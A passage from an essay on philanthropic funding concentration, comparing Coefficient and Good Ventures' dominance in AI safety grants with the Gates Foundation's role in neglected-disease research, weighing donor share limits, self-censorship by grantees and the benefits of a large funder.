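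Coefficient also says it sometimes finds excellent projects that Good Ventures chooses not to support. It estimates that the grants it can recommend to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last grants Good Ventures makes in AI safety. If Good Ventures funded projects purely by expected value, it would shift money to the better ones until the gap closed. A gap this large suggests that Good Ventures turns those projects down for reasons other than a shortage of money.

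Good Ventures' preferences are only part of the explanation, since some policy groups need donors who match their politics or region. The estimate is Coefficient's own, from an article that was meant to attract donors and gives no calculation. It still deserves some weight because it implies that Coefficient's biggest partner is passing up better grants, which is awkward for a grantmaker to publish.

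Many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures, so another donor's dollar can allow Good Ventures to give about one more. If a grantee limits each donor to a share *c* of its budget, one donor can give at most *c*/(1 − *c*) times what everyone else gives. That is a dollar for each dollar from others under a 50% limit, and 33 cents under DNDi's 25% limit.

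Such a limit protects a grantee's independence, but it can make a funding cut worse. If one donor already provides the maximum 50% and the other donors withdraw $1 million, the grantee has to either turn down $1 million from its main donor too or break its own rule.

Most of the field could not have followed a 50% rule in 2025 because other donors gave too little. The other grantmakers gave $157 million, so if every grantee had applied the rule and had no other income, Coefficient could have given at most $157 million of the $409 million it gave. The remaining $252 million had to go to organisations that depended on Coefficient for more than half of their philanthropic money, unless grantees had donors missing from Manifund's table.

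Outside accounts broadly match Coefficient's. In December 2024 Todd listed several kinds of work that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could be sentient, and groups in the rationality community, which had worried about AI for many years. Lewars suggests that many organisations plan around Coefficient's likely reaction. If so, this may be the most serious effect of concentration, because Coefficient never sees the proposals that people decide not to write.

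Nobody has measured how common such planning is, and neither Lewars nor Todd is a detached observer. The evidence for self-censorship in AI safety is about as good as the evidence for Kochi's cartel, since both rest on plausible reports from people in a position to know. An anonymous survey could provide better evidence by asking organisations which projects they had dropped or changed to please a funder, and whether they would have done the same for several smaller funders.

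### The case for a dominant funder

The strongest reason to welcome a dominant funder is that the field might otherwise have much less money. If Gates had never worked on neglected diseases, philanthropic research funding in 2023 might have been closer to $154 million than $929 million. The field would have looked more diverse but had far fewer trials. This comparison assumes that nobody would have taken Gates's place. That is hard to test, but it is roughly what happened in nuclear security after MacArthur left.

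PDPs have contributed to more than 85 products that have benefited over 2.4 billion people, according to a session description for the World Health Summit, which the Medicines for Malaria Venture co-hosted. This is the PDPs' own account, and governments and companies paid for much of the work. But Gates has been the PDPs' largest funder by far, so at least some of those products very likely depended on its money.

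A large funder can also make up for cuts by other funders. In 2023, governments cut their funding for neglected-disease research by $103 million and companies cut theirs by $52 million. Impact Global Health reports that philanthropists, mostly Gates, gave $125 million more, replacing about four-fifths of the loss. This stabilising effect is well documented, but only for that one year. Gates's funding had fallen in each of the previous three years, including 2022, when the field's total dropped by about $350 million.

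Some projects are too expensive for small donors even when they pool their money. Impact Global Health puts the cost of testing M72 at $500 million, more than three times what all philanthropists except Gates gave to neglected-disease research in 2023. The same is true in AI safety, where Coefficient's $160 million award to Resolution was larger than all the other grantmakers' 2025 giving combined.

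Coefficient also confirmed that award in only six weeks, which would be difficult for a committee of funders with different rules. Speed is most valuable in a fast-changing field like AI, though it also means that mistakes do harm sooner. Nobody has compared the results of Coefficient's fast grants with those of slower ones, so the evidence shows that a dominant funder can act quickly, but not that it chooses better grants.

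A grantmaker with a large budget can employ specialists full-time and see most of the proposals in its field. Impact Global Health says individual funders often decide how much to spend on a disease without a clear idea of what others are spending. A dominant funder has less of this problem because it makes more of the decisions itself. But expertise doesn't prevent large errors of judgement. Coefficient was slow to fund technical safety despite having more AI safety staff and grantees than anyone else.

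Having many donors also costs money. DNDi, which has dozens, spent €2.9 million on fundraising in 2025, about three-quarters of what the Gates Foundation gave it. It would need to raise money even with fewer donors, but each one requires its own applications and reports, with separate deadlines. Smaller organisations may be unable to afford the staff for this, and a single large grant lets them spend more time on their main work.

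Government funding also has weaknesses. Australia's aid programme paid PDPs nothing in 2023 because it was between five-year funding rounds. Impact Global Health argues that American research money often reflects the interests of American soldiers and scientists more than the needs of poorer countries. In the Devex interview *The new reality of R&D funding for neglected tropical diseases*, a DNDi fundraiser said that government support for this research had fallen while philanthropic funding was increasing. An organisation that loses government money may have to rely more on foundations, even if it thinks this is unwise.

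The Gates Foundation says it plans to spend $200 billion over 20 years and close by 2045, after spending $100 billion in its first 25 years. Few governments can promise anything for that long, and 20 years is enough time to take a drug from the laboratory to patients. The foundation's 2025 spending of $8.47 billion was a record, although Devex's *The top grantees of the Gates Foundation in 2025* shows that the value of its new grants fell from $5.4 billion to $4.5 billion.

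A funder that supports a cause for many years may still cut a grantee's funding, as DNDi found when the Gates Foundation cut its river blindness grant by three-quarters. The foundation's spending plan could also make the field more dependent on it before it closes. If the foundation gave a fifth more to neglected-disease research than it did in 2023, and other philanthropists' giving stayed at its 2023 level, they would have to give seven times as much to replace the foundation's funding, up from six times.

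The other funders have time to prepare. To replace the foundation's 2023 level of funding by 2045, they would have to increase their giving by about 10% a year from 2026. Their giving fell by almost a third between 2020 and 2023.
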